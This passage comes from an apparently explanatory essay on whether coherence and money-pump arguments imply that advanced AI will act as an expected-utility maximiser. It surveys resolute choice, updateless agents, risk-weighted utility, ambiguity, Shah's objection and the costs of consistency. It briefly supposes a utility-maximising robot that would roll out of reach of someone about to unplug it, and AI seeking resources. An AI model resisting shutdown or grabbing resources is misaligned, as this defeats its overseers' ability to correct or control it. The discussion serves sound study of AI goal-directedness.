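| 00 to 89 | Nothing | 1 cent poorer | 1 cent poorer |
| 90 | $1 million | $1 million, less 2 cents | 1 cent poorer |
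| 91 to 99 | $1 million | $1 million, less 2 cents | $5 million, less 1 cent |

An agent that keeps to the plan gets a million dollars less on one roll than if it had never touched the switch, and four million more on nine others, so it gets something for the penny it pays.

Foresight alone would not protect the agent. Gustafsson describes a trap that works on agents who look ahead, and the same switch can illustrate it. Suppose the switch starts at B, and the agent knows that if the tens die shows 9, someone will offer to move it to A for free. An agent that cannot commit itself foresees that it will accept, so it effectively holds the lottery it likes less. If someone offers beforehand to lock the switch at B for a penny, it will pay. A resolute agent would not need the lock, because it could get the same lottery for nothing by refusing the later offer. The forum post *On The Independence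 Axiom*, which argues for dropping the axiom, at first held that planning around one's future choices was enough to avoid money pumps, but a correction was added after Thornley objected.

A resolute agent faces a difficulty just after the 9, when it refuses a certain million that it would normally prefer to a 90 per cent chance of five million. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent might do this and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers the million, it is acting against its own preferences. If making the plan changed its preferences, the original ones were not good enough to protect it. If making the plan removed its ability to accept the million, it had an extra option that the original problem did not include, and someone could charge it for using that option.

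In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that an agent's preferences may go on taking a risk into account after the danger has passed. An agent with such preferences that has just run a 90 per cent risk of getting nothing still prefers B after the die shows 9, so it neither defies its preferences nor changes them. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a risk that has passed, since nothing the agent gave up earlier can affect what it gets now. He compares it to honouring a sunk cost.

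He may be right about rationality, but a forecast needs a claim about what machines will do, as Thornley argued about completeness. A program can easily store a plan and carry it out unless somebody designs it to reconsider.

### Hammond's argument for independence

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if an agent making choices in stages carries out its plans and bases each choice only on the outcomes it can still reach. Economists call the second condition consequentialism, though it isn't the moral theory of that name.

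The core of the proof starts with an agent that prefers A to B. With probability *p* it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will get C. If it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so by the second requirement it takes A. By the first requirement, it must have planned to do so, so at the start it preferred *p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C. Because this holds for any C and any *p*, the agent's preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

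*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret, using an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could foresee, unlike losing a sensible bet. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid all such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy both independence and a similar condition for events without stated probabilities.

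A resolute agent rejects Hammond's second requirement, and the proof does not show that it will lose anything by doing so. Carrying out its plans protects an agent from the switch trade. Consequentialism therefore needs a separate defence, and the obvious one is that an agent who violates it passes up something it would otherwise prefer. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* made this point, and found it odd to worry about money pumps but not about this. The strength of the argument depends on whether one judges the agent from the start of the decision tree or from the middle, because from the start, refusing the million is part of the plan the agent liked best.

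### Choosing a policy before observing anything

In a comment on the forum post *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. An "updateless" agent continues to care about those worlds. It chooses a policy covering everything it might observe, and then follows it. Garrabrant held that reflectively stable agents, meaning those that would not choose to rewrite themselves, are updateless.

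This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because self-modification could remove the loss in the switch trade without removing the violation of independence. Before the roll, an agent with Allais's preferences would like its later self to leave the switch at B. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove its habit of moving the switch back, but no reason to change its preferences between the lotteries. A designer who only wanted to stop the agent from wasting pennies could settle for the same change.

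Garrabrant's own example of a reasonable violation is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. His rule for such cases amounts to multiplying their expected utilities together, which favours plans that give something to both. Suppose their utilities are these:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 |

If Alice and Bob can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, Atlanta scores 10 × 2 = 20 and Boston 5 × 6 = 30, so they move to Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, in which case they will move there. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 6 and Bob's is 8.4, for a score of 50.4. With Boston as the fallback, the expected utilities are 5 and 9.2, for a score of 46. So Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback, because Bob will probably get his way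 anyway. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

If the job falls through and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny, they refuse, because they are still following the policy they chose at the start. An onlooker could also notice that they prefer a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Boston and a one-quarter chance of Atlanta to either city for certain, because the lottery scores 6.25 × 5 = 31.25, more than either city. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all its prizes.

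An updateless agent can violate independence safely, but it doesn't have to. It could also choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai, who set out updateless decision theory in 2009, recalled in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that his version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder. Another commenter on the post where Garrabrant wrote noted that an expected-utility maximiser may be close to stable under self-modification. So we can't tell from stability alone which kind of agent optimisation will produce.

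### A rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes

Garrabrant's couple violate independence because they are two people, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule under which a single person can violate it because of their attitude to risk. BSPS's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes the book as an argument against Savage about how people should choose, whereas many similar models only describe how people do choose.

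To apply the rule, list the outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *xₙ*. The agent is sure of getting at least *x*₁. It then has some chance of improving on that to *x*₂, a smaller chance of improving again to *x*₃, and so on. Expected utility weights each improvement by the probability of getting it. Buchak's rule first passes that probability through a function *r*, which rises from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the agent cares about improvements it may not get:

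REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*pₙ*)[*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ*₋₁)],

where *pᵢ* is the probability of getting *xᵢ* or better. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has an *r* below *p*. For example, let *r*(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*), and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 85 and 100. A 90 per cent chance of $5 million is then worth (0.9/1.1) × 100 = 81.8, less than the 85 of a certain million. The same calculation for all four of Allais's options gives:

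| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $1 million for certain | 85 | 85 |
| 1B: 90% chance of $5 million | 90 | 81.8 |
| 2A: 10% chance of $1 million | 8.5 | 4.47 |
| 2B: 9% chance of $5 million | 9 | 4.71 |

The expected-utility maximiser chooses 1B and 2B, while the risk-weighted agent chooses 1A and 2B, as most people do. The risk-weighted agent would still fall for the switch trade if it reapplied the rule after each roll, so it too needs to be resolute.

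But resolute agents with such preferences may be hard to tell from expected-utility maximisers. A single coin toss for a utility of 0 or 100 is worth only 33 to the agent in the example. If it faces 100 such tosses and their utilities add up, it should judge the series as one plan. The total is very likely to be close to 5,000, so under the agent's rule the series is worth about 4,800, or 48 a toss, close to the expected utility of 50. *On The Independence Axiom* credits a more general result of this kind to Stuart Armstrong, and points out that the gambles must be independent and their results must add up. Caution still makes a difference when one gamble is much larger than the rest, or when each result multiplies the stakes of the next.

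### When the agent doesn't know the probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. They also prefer a $100 bet on black or yellow to a $100 bet on red or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). Each choice is for the bet whose odds are known.

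One way to model such a person is to give them a set of probability functions, one for every mixture of balls the urn might hold. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing with such a set. As Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, states it, the value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility under any probability function in the set *C*:

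*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *s* ranges over the possible states of the world. If utility is proportional to money, the four bets have these values:

| Bet | Range of expected winnings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 to $67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 to $100 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

The rule therefore recommends red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

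An agent that follows the rule one step at a time can lose money, much as it can with the switch. Suppose it holds the bet on red or yellow and pays a penny to swap it for black or yellow. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100 and the agent has wasted a penny. If it is not, the agent must choose between red and black. After it updates each probability function, the worst-case expected payoff is $33 for red and nothing for black, so it pays another penny to swap back.

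Hill replies that the objection assumes the agent saw the first swap as part of a plan for the moment when it hears "yellow" or "not yellow". If the agent thought it might hear something else, or nothing, it was also planning for those situations, and its earlier and later choices need not conflict. Hill proves that if the agent did expect exactly one of those two announcements, and its plans agree with its later choices, then its set of probabilities must have a special form that does not produce Ellsberg's choices. On this account, if an observer tells the agent beforehand that it will hear either "yellow" or "not yellow", Ellsberg's pattern should disappear.

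An agent whose choices do not change in this way may turn down free information. If it holds the bet on black or yellow and foresees that the announcement would make it swap to red, it would rather not hear the announcement, because hearing it reduces the worst case from $67 to $33. An expected-utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid free information, because it can always ignore what it hears. Hill argues that refusing is reasonable when the information would interfere with other information the agent expected to receive, since it is then not really free. A resolute agent does not need to refuse, as it can listen and keep its bet.

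### Two bets and a sure five dollars

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga objected that agents without precise probabilities can pass up a sure gain. He imagined two bets on the same statement, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not the statement is true.

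Suppose an agent can say only that the statement's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.8. In the worst case, the expected value of the first bet is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −$5, and that of the second is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −$7.50. If the agent considers each bet in isolation, it refuses both.

The main reply is that the agent should judge the bets together, since it knows both are coming. Taking both is worth $5 whatever the probability, which is better than taking one or neither. An agent that uses the worst-case rule will take both if it looks ahead. Once it has the first bet, accepting the second changes a worst case of −$5 into a certain gain of $5, so it can predict that it will accept.

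Elga's objection has more force against a looser rule, which lets the agent choose any option unless some alternative is better under every probability in its set. Under that rule, the agent may refuse the first bet and then the second. To forbid this, one has to require the agent to take the second bet because it refused the first, even though the first can no longer affect what it wins. Gustafsson would object to this for the same reason he objects to resolute choice. Whether imprecise probabilities lead to missed gains therefore depends on the decision rule used with them and on whether the agent may take past choices into account.

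### Infra-Bayesianism

The urn has only 61 possible mixtures, so an agent could treat them as equally likely. A machine that has to learn about the world has a harder problem. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses about its environment and shifts probability between them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees that it will learn to do well assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But the real world contains the learner itself and other agents as complicated as it is, so no hypothesis it can compute will describe the world completely.

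AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability functions, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the others unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the unspecified features.

Suppose a machine outputs a 0 or a 1 in each round, and the agent can either guess the digit, winning $1 if it is right, or take 60 cents. One hypothesis is that every second digit is a 1 and the rest could be anything. If this is true, the agent can win $1 on every second round by guessing 1. On the other rounds, the best guarantee it can get from guessing is an expected 50 cents, by tossing a coin, so it takes the 60 cents. It averages 80 cents a round, however complicated the source of the remaining digits is. If a hypothesis like this is true, under suitable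 conditions the agent will learn to earn at least what the hypothesis guarantees. Oesterheld and colleagues' bounded agents have a similar guarantee.

Kosoy and Appel also changed how the agent learns from an observation. The agent with the urn swapped back because it adjusted each probability function separately. Their agent keeps a record, for each probability function, of how much utility it stood to gain in the cases that did not occur. This is enough for its later choices to match the policy it would have chosen at the start, so it is updateless in Garrabrant's sense.

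Judging policies by their worst case can be too pessimistic. If a hypothesis allows a disaster that the agent cannot prevent, every policy has the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another. The theory's usefulness depends on finding hypotheses that are broad enough to be true but still specific enough to guide action.

### Risks that no price can justify

Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that an agent will not accept any chance of it in return for some lesser benefit. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not run any risk of death for the second bar.

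Suppose an agent prefers one bar to any lottery between two bars and death, however small the chance of death. If it also prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, then by transitivity it prefers two bars less a penny to any such lottery. As Bales showed, the agent will therefore pay a penny to avoid the risk of death no matter how small that risk is, but this is not a sure loss.

Gustafsson thinks this is nearly as bad as a sure loss, since an exploiter can collect a fixed payment in return for almost nothing. He also calls it fanatical, because an agent that cares infinitely more about one outcome than another should be willing to pay any finite amount for a tiny change in the chance of that outcome. Bales doubts that this would make an AI easy to exploit. His example is a system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. If a stranger demands £100 and promises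 an infinite benefit, the system has to consider that the stranger may be lying, and that the £100 might do more to prevent infinite suffering elsewhere.

He sees some promise in keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, and an observer would lose little by doing so. An agent that pays a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death might be violating continuity, or it might just regard death as worse than losing $10 million. Paying a penny to avoid a smaller risk would only raise that figure, so no finite number of such choices can show that the axiom has failed.

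### Are these the better theory?

Yudkowsky allowed that something better than probability theory and expected utility might exist. An agent can also avoid sure losses by following these rules, which weakens his argument that no rival has comparable support. It is harder to show that any of them is better than expected utility. Risk-weighted utility is better for an agent that cares about the spread of its results, but only by that agent's own standard. *On The Independence Axiom* treats the number of theorists who have relaxed independence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley answered that some of the best-known theories that relax it, such as Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, are meant to describe how people behave, not to improve on expected utility.

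Infra-Bayesianism has the strongest case of the four because it addresses a limitation that every real agent has. It also includes expected utility as the special case in which each set has a single member. But nobody has shown that strong optimisation leads to it, so it is better seen as a candidate for the theory whose existence Yudkowsky could not rule out.

Arbital's condition that a predictable incoherence must lead to something like the circular taxi ride is too strict. An observer who knew that an agent used the worst-case rule could predict that it would bet on red and then on black or yellow. No single probability function fits that pair of bets, but neither bet is a mistake the agent would want to correct. The agent could be efficient relative to the observer and still not look like an expected-utility maximiser.

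A resolute agent would show a different pattern of choices. Offered a guaranteed million or a 90 per cent chance of five million at the outset, it takes the million. Offered the same two options after the tens die shows 9, it takes the chance of five million. Expected utility over amounts of money predicts the same choice both times. An observer who saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent was bold and wrongly predict that it would also take the gamble at the outset.

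## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

The critics so far have argued that a capable agent might not maximise expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah instead argued, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), that every agent, even one that does nothing useful, maximises the expected value of some utility function, so we learn nothing from being told that an agent does. If Shah is right, Yudkowsky's prediction that people won't catch a strongly optimised agent in an inconsistency is true but uninformative, because they couldn't catch any agent in one.

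### A robot that only twitches

Shah's argument is a recipe for turning any behaviour into a utility function. Start with the agent's policy for every possible sequence of events. Call a whole sequence of states and actions, from beginning to end, a trajectory. Then let

*U*(trajectory) = 1 if the agent does what its policy prescribes at every step, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows its policy gets a utility of 1 whatever else happens, so its expected utility is 1. Any alternative departs from the policy with some probability *q*, so its expected utility is 1 − *q*. This is never more than 1, so the agent maximises expected utility.

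Shah's own version gives the agent 1 point for each step at which it follows its policy, and adds up the points. A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that an agent can sometimes score more by disobeying its policy. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch constantly, and its tenth twitch will send it down a flight of stairs and break it. It scores 10 if it obeys the policy, but 99 if it stays still at step ten and then twitches 90 more times. Giving the whole trajectory a single score avoids the problem. Shah replied that he had assumed an agent that runs for ever, for which either version works.

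The twitching robot is one of his three examples. The others are an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. All three maximise expected utility under the recipe. There is no particular way to exploit any of them, but it is hard to say that the robot prefers anything.

Unlike the robot that only twitches, a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would keep away from the stairs and might try to secure its supply of electricity. If the robot that only twitches falls and breaks, the recipe still gives it a utility function under which falling at that moment was its best option.

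Even the circular taxi rides maximise a utility function, and one that is less contrived. Suppose the agent most values being in San Francisco after its first ride, in San Jose after its second and in Berkeley after its third. Each fare then buys something it wants. Bales makes the same argument about an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time.

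Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits such functions because it doesn't specify what an outcome is. With ten outcomes, an agent can face 45 pairwise choices, and if it is consistent, one ranking of the ten determines them all. If it also chooses between lotteries over those outcomes, ten numbers determine infinitely many more choices. A utility function is therefore informative when the same ten outcomes keep coming up. But if each outcome is a whole trajectory, only one ever happens, so an observer never sees the agent choose between the same trajectories twice.

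Shah did not conclude that advanced AI would be aimless, and he agreed that nobody would build a highly capable robot that only twitches. But he argued that this is a fact about the people who build robots, and that the theorem doesn't imply it. Intelligence doesn't imply it either, since a machine could contain an excellent model of the world that had no influence on what it did.

### States or trajectories

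About ten weeks later, Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked what an inconsistent agent would look like. The axioms concern what an agent would choose, at one moment, between lotteries over mutually exclusive outcomes. Once one outcome has happened, the agent's preferences among the others can change. Someone who has just won a million dollars may care less about other prizes without being inconsistent.

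Yudkowsky's prediction, by contrast, is about behaviour that people observe over time. An observer sees a limited number of choices, made at different moments, and doesn't know what the agent would have chosen in other cases. To judge those choices by the axioms, the observer has to decide what the outcomes are. Ngo considered two ways to define them.

The first is that an outcome is the state of the world at one moment. Each state *s* has a fixed utility *u*(*s*), and the agent aims for the highest total over time. The value *V*(*s*) of being in a state is then its own utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

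*V*(*s*) = *u*(*s*) + max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′),

where *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. On this definition, the taxi loop is a mistake. At least one of the three cities has a utility no lower than the other two. Three days there are worth at least as much as one day in each, and involve no fares. So whatever the cities are worth to the agent, it should at some point stop riding, provided it can stay put and would rather keep its money.

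The other possibility is that an outcome is an entire trajectory. Going round in circles may then be part of the trajectory the agent likes best, and Shah's recipe can rationalise any other behaviour in the same way. Yudkowsky can't have meant this, since he uses the taxi rides as an example of inconsistency. But no theorem requires an agent's utilities to be defined over states.

Ngo also thought that defining utility over states excludes too much. Suppose an author wants someone to read her book in each of the next thousand years. No single state of the world contains enough information to show whether she succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who keep promises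 because they made them also care about more than the world's final state.

One could object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the present state of the universe in principle contains a record of the book's readers. Ngo replied that a forecast about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics. Besides, if every state contained a record of its whole past, preferences over states would rule out as little behaviour as preferences over trajectories.

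Something similar happens if the observer describes states in full detail. A traveller who returns to Berkeley is slightly older and remembers the trip, so she is not in the state she started from. In ordinary life we ignore such differences. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But the axioms don't require an agent to ignore these differences.

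Ngo later noted that any behaviour can also count as maximising expected utility if the agent is indifferent between all outcomes or has strange enough beliefs. A rider with such beliefs, who is convinced against all the evidence that the next taxi will have a suitcase of cash on the back seat, has a good reason to keep paying fares. Bales therefore thinks we would have to constrain an advanced system's probabilities as well as its utilities, for example by assuming that the probabilities roughly fit the evidence.

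Ngo argued that the prediction is meaningful only if outcomes are sorted by the features people consider important, and that the standard coherence arguments no longer apply once outcomes are sorted this way. He preferred to ask whether an agent is goal-directed, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the broad argument.

### Outcomes that somebody could care about

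Wei Dai replied to Ngo by proposing that outcomes be defined as groups of possible trajectories, rather than as momentary states or single trajectories. Two trajectories would belong to the same group if the difference between them is unlikely to matter to any optimisation process in our world. Such differences are irrelevant because an optimisation process removes only what counts as a loss by its own standard.

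Suppose a robot jerks left or right at random 100 times. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they all belong to the same group because nobody cares which one the robot follows. A utility function over groups therefore can't distinguish the sequence the robot produces from the others.

People may care whether the robot moves at all, since moving uses electricity, so a utility function could give 1 to moving and 0 to standing still. This function can be tested, because a robot maximising it would roll out of reach of someone about to unplug it if it could. A robot that only twitches would stay where it is, so the function doesn't describe it. However, that robot still maximises a function that gives every group the same utility, so Dai's proposal needs an additional rule against agents that are indifferent to everything.

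The proposal handles Ngo's book example well. People care whether a book found readers every year, so a thousand years of unbroken readership is a different outcome from a thousand years with a gap, even if the world looks the same at the end. The proposal also distinguishes someone who commutes to San Francisco for work from someone who pays to ride in circles and gets nothing for the fare. This distinction depends on what the relevant processes optimise for. If a taxi company trained a program to run up fares, riding in circles would serve its purpose.

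Ngo agreed with Shah that nobody would build an agent with a really weird utility function, but thought that once an argument relies on facts about which goals to expect, coherence adds little to it. Dai answered that Yudkowsky's claim at least has a reasonable interpretation that isn't empty, although he was unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw from it.

### Limited resources and choices not yet made

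In another exchange with Shah, a reader argued that it is misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. Every coherence theorem starts from some notion of outcomes or resources, and its conclusion is trivial only if that notion is trivial. Even a bacterium has to use limited energy efficiently to find food, so a theorem could make a falsifiable prediction about how it swims.

Shah accepted that the theorems have content if one assumes that the agent has a limited resource, doesn't care how the resource is spent, and does care about other things that the resource can affect. Under these assumptions, the taxi loop can't be explained as maximising utility, because it uses up $150 and leaves the rider in the same city. The assumption about spending is essential, because a rider who enjoys taxis could take the same loop for the sake of the three rides.

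The reader also thought that the objection weakens if we know what a system would do in other situations. We can often find this out for software. Researchers could save a program's state, run three copies from it, and give one copy a choice between San Francisco and Berkeley, another a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and the last a choice between Berkeley and San Jose. If the copies' choices form a circle, sunburn or memories of earlier rides can't explain it.

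Shah agreed that such knowledge gives the description content, but asked how anyone could have it about an AI when all they know is that it is intelligent. A defender of the program could also still insist that getting San Francisco instead of Berkeley is a different outcome from getting San Francisco instead of San Jose. Shah's recipe, after all, already covers what an agent would do after every possible sequence of events. Further tests can reveal an inconsistency only once we decide which outcomes to count as the same.

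Both acknowledged that this is often easy to decide for a particular system. It is usually obvious, for example, that a delivery company's software should treat fuel as a cost. They largely agreed in the end, because Shah was objecting to abstract arguments that aren't about any particular system.

### Descriptions that are shorter than the behaviour

A description can fit an agent perfectly and still be useless for predicting it. Ronny Fernandez (2019) made this point in reply to Shah, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that everything maximises some utility function, but argued that what matters is whether treating a system as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict what it will do.

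Treating a system as a utility maximiser might be best because it saves effort. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but they would usually do better to ask what they would play if they were trying to win.

A utility function might also give the shortest accurate description of an agent's behaviour, though not for the twitching robot. A program could predict that robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the entire world, worked out the consequences of every movement the robot could make, and picked the movement that maximises the function from Shah's recipe would be far longer and no more accurate.

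The same applies to any behaviour described by the recipe, because the recipe builds the agent's policy into the utility function. The length of the resulting description is roughly

length of the policy + length of the instructions for maximising,

which is always more than the length of the policy alone. A utility function shortens the description only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it predicts. For example, the rules that define a win at chess fit on a page, while a table of good moves would need an entry for every position. The recipe is no help with forecasting either, since nobody can write down the function without already knowing what the agent will do.

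Shah objected that Fernandez's test counts too many things as goal-directed. Many of his relatives have no better way to understand a laptop than as something with its own goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This counts against the version of the test based on saving effort, because the effort saved depends on what the observer knows. The version based on program length avoids this problem, though the choice of programming language can change the lengths by up to a fixed amount.

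Another reader pointed out that applying the test requires working out how the system behaves and comparing that with what various utility maximisers would do. Someone who can do this may be able to answer their questions about the system directly. Researchers have turned comparisons of this kind into formal measures of how well the agent description fits.

Fernandez's test suits Yudkowsky's claim because the claim is about how an agent looks to people, not about which utility functions exist. On this reading, Yudkowsky claims that a fairly simple set of beliefs and utilities will predict a strongly optimised agent better than any other description people can use. This could be false, but Fernandez expected it to be true of most systems more intelligent than we are. He left the argument for another occasion.

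### What training on results removes

In 2021, AI Impacts replied to Shah that the pressures described by coherence arguments still push agents towards having goals. People were still debating Shah's post in 2026, and one commenter wrote that he had missed how the original argument works. If an agent trains in almost any environment that scores it on outcomes, strategies that involve circular trades will score badly, so training will remove them. Evolution does the same to animals, which is why most of them behave as if they ranked what they want. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for trajectories that contain circular trades, but training on outcomes would eliminate this preference along with the trades.

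Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts, and that Shah's point was only that people can't leave out the first. The first part is a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways people worry about, such as acquiring resources. Training an agent on results is a good reason to think it cares about outcomes, and developers already train AI systems this way, especially when a program can check the final answer. The same commenter strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no theorem that guarantees it, and thought earlier versions of the argument had assumed it without saying so.

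The reply is right about the logic. An agent's utilities attach to results because its training scored results, so the expectation is only as strong as the match between what developers score and what an observer takes the outcomes to be.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute it takes. A short cut across a neighbour's lawn would save three minutes, but the developers take off five points for using it. The trained robot will go the long way round. An observer who assumes that it cares only about speed will see it waste three minutes on every trip, and could predict the waste, while one who knows about the penalty will see no mistake. Developers who score how a system does its work, as well as what it achieves, are training it to have preferences over trajectories.

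Such preferences may matter less for some goals. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that an agent will behave more as if it cared about states the further off its goal is and the more its actions are only means to that goal. For example, an agent with a plan for the next century has little reason to prefer one route to the airport over another.

### How much the added premise explains

All these replies add some version of the premise that the agent's preferences concern a limited set of outcomes that an observer can recognise when they recur, and that the agent treats resources such as money and energy as means to those outcomes. The outcomes can include past events, such as whether a book had readers, as long as we say so beforehand. We also have to assume that the agent is not indifferent to nearly everything and that its beliefs are reasonable.

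The theorem provides none of this. Bales suggests looking for it in research on current AI systems, if advanced systems turn out to be developed from them, or in the idea that successful agents will tend to have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because these take less computation.

Bales then wonders whether we might not need the expected-utility model if we knew what a system was trying to achieve and that it was reasonably good at choosing the means. He thinks choosing between the model and this description of the system would be a mistake, and recommends using several models together.

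The argument that an AI would be dangerous rests almost entirely on an assumption about what the AI wants. Shah pointed out that the usual arguments for danger should apply equally in a world without chance, where the AI could foresee exactly what would happen. In that world the axioms would require little more than transitivity, and nobody could work out from transitivity alone that an AI will try to seize resources.

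Consistency adds information about how an agent will look from outside that the premise doesn't provide. A rider might care only about which city they are in and how much money they have, and still pay to go round in circles. Given the premise, this rider is making a mistake, but we need Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation to predict that a highly optimised rider won't make it.

Consistency also lets an observer predict choices the agent has not yet made. Suppose an observer has seen an agent choose between cities nine times, preferring the first of ten cities to the second, the second to the third, and so on down to the tenth. If the agent is consistent, the observer can work out which city it will choose in each of the other 36 pairs, but otherwise the nine choices are no guide to the rest.

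## The case that full consistency is not worth its cost

Even if every inconsistency exposes an agent to some loss, and everyone agrees on what the outcomes are, removing a particular inconsistency may not be worth the trouble. Bales argues that often it is not, so optimisation pressure will stop before an agent becomes fully immune to exploitation. He accepts that the pressure exists and will probably make a system less exploitable.

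Yudkowsky didn't expect perfect coherence either, but he thought that any large inconsistency people could predict would be worth correcting. Bales's argument challenges that last claim.

### How much protection consistency gives

An agent with circular preferences loses nothing until it encounters the trades that complete the circle. Someone can exploit it only if they know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and can supply the goods. If the circle involves a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Ordinary events can also cause a loss without an exploiter, but Bales thinks this justifies removing only the inconsistencies that such events are likely to expose.

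Consistent preferences also give little protection against people who mean harm. An employer can exploit someone who has no other way to earn a living, a fraudster can lie, an investor can trade on better information, and a state can threaten to invade. These methods work just as well on a victim who obeys all four axioms, so an exploiter who can't use a money pump may use one of them instead.

A rough calculation combines these points. Let *L* be the loss if somebody exploits an inconsistency, *q* the chance that somebody will, and *s* the chance that the same person would otherwise have taken the same amount by another route. If removing the inconsistency costs *c*, it is worth doing only if

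*q*(1 − *s*)*L* > *c*.

If an inconsistency gives an agent a 1 per cent chance of being exploited and losing $10,000, repairing it would be worth $100 if the repair were sure to prevent the loss. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the exploiter would find another way, the repair is worth $10.

For the mistakes Yudkowsky had in mind, *q* may be much larger. If ordinary people can predict that an agent will keep paying for trades that return it to where it started, some of them will probably offer it those trades. Bales also leaves open whether AI systems could exploit one another more easily than people do, for instance by obtaining each other's source code.

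### What consistency costs

Effort put into making an agent's preferences consistent could go into something else. An agent that trades shares may lose far more through ignorance of the market than through circular preferences, so its developers might do better to teach it finance. This tradeoff matters less as the developers' resources grow, because with enough resources they could do both. Consistency also takes computation, and an agent with a detailed picture of the world may need more computation to achieve it than any machine can provide.

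Bales adds a less obvious cost, which arises when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is considering giving its successor transitive preferences. If the successor keeps the preferences for A over B and for B over C, transitivity requires it to prefer A to C, which is the opposite of what the AI prefers. Breaking the circle somewhere else only moves the disagreement:

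| Successor's ranking, best first | Where it goes against the AI's preferences |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Chooses A over C |
| B, C, A | Chooses B over A |
| C, A, B | Chooses C over B |

Suppose the AI gives its successor the ranking A, B, C. If the successor holds C, it will pay a penny to swap it for A. The AI prefers C to A, so in the AI's view the successor has paid a penny to make things worse. A successor indifferent between all three would not pay for any swap, but it would also ignore all three of the AI's preferences.

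The AI has to weigh this against what the successor saves. Suppose a seller offers an agent holding A a series of swaps at a penny each: C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The AI would pay three cents and end up where it started, while the successor would refuse the first offer and pay nothing. So the better design depends on which choices come up. If the successor will often face a single choice between A and C, and hardly ever a full round of offers, the AI has a reason to keep its circular preferences.

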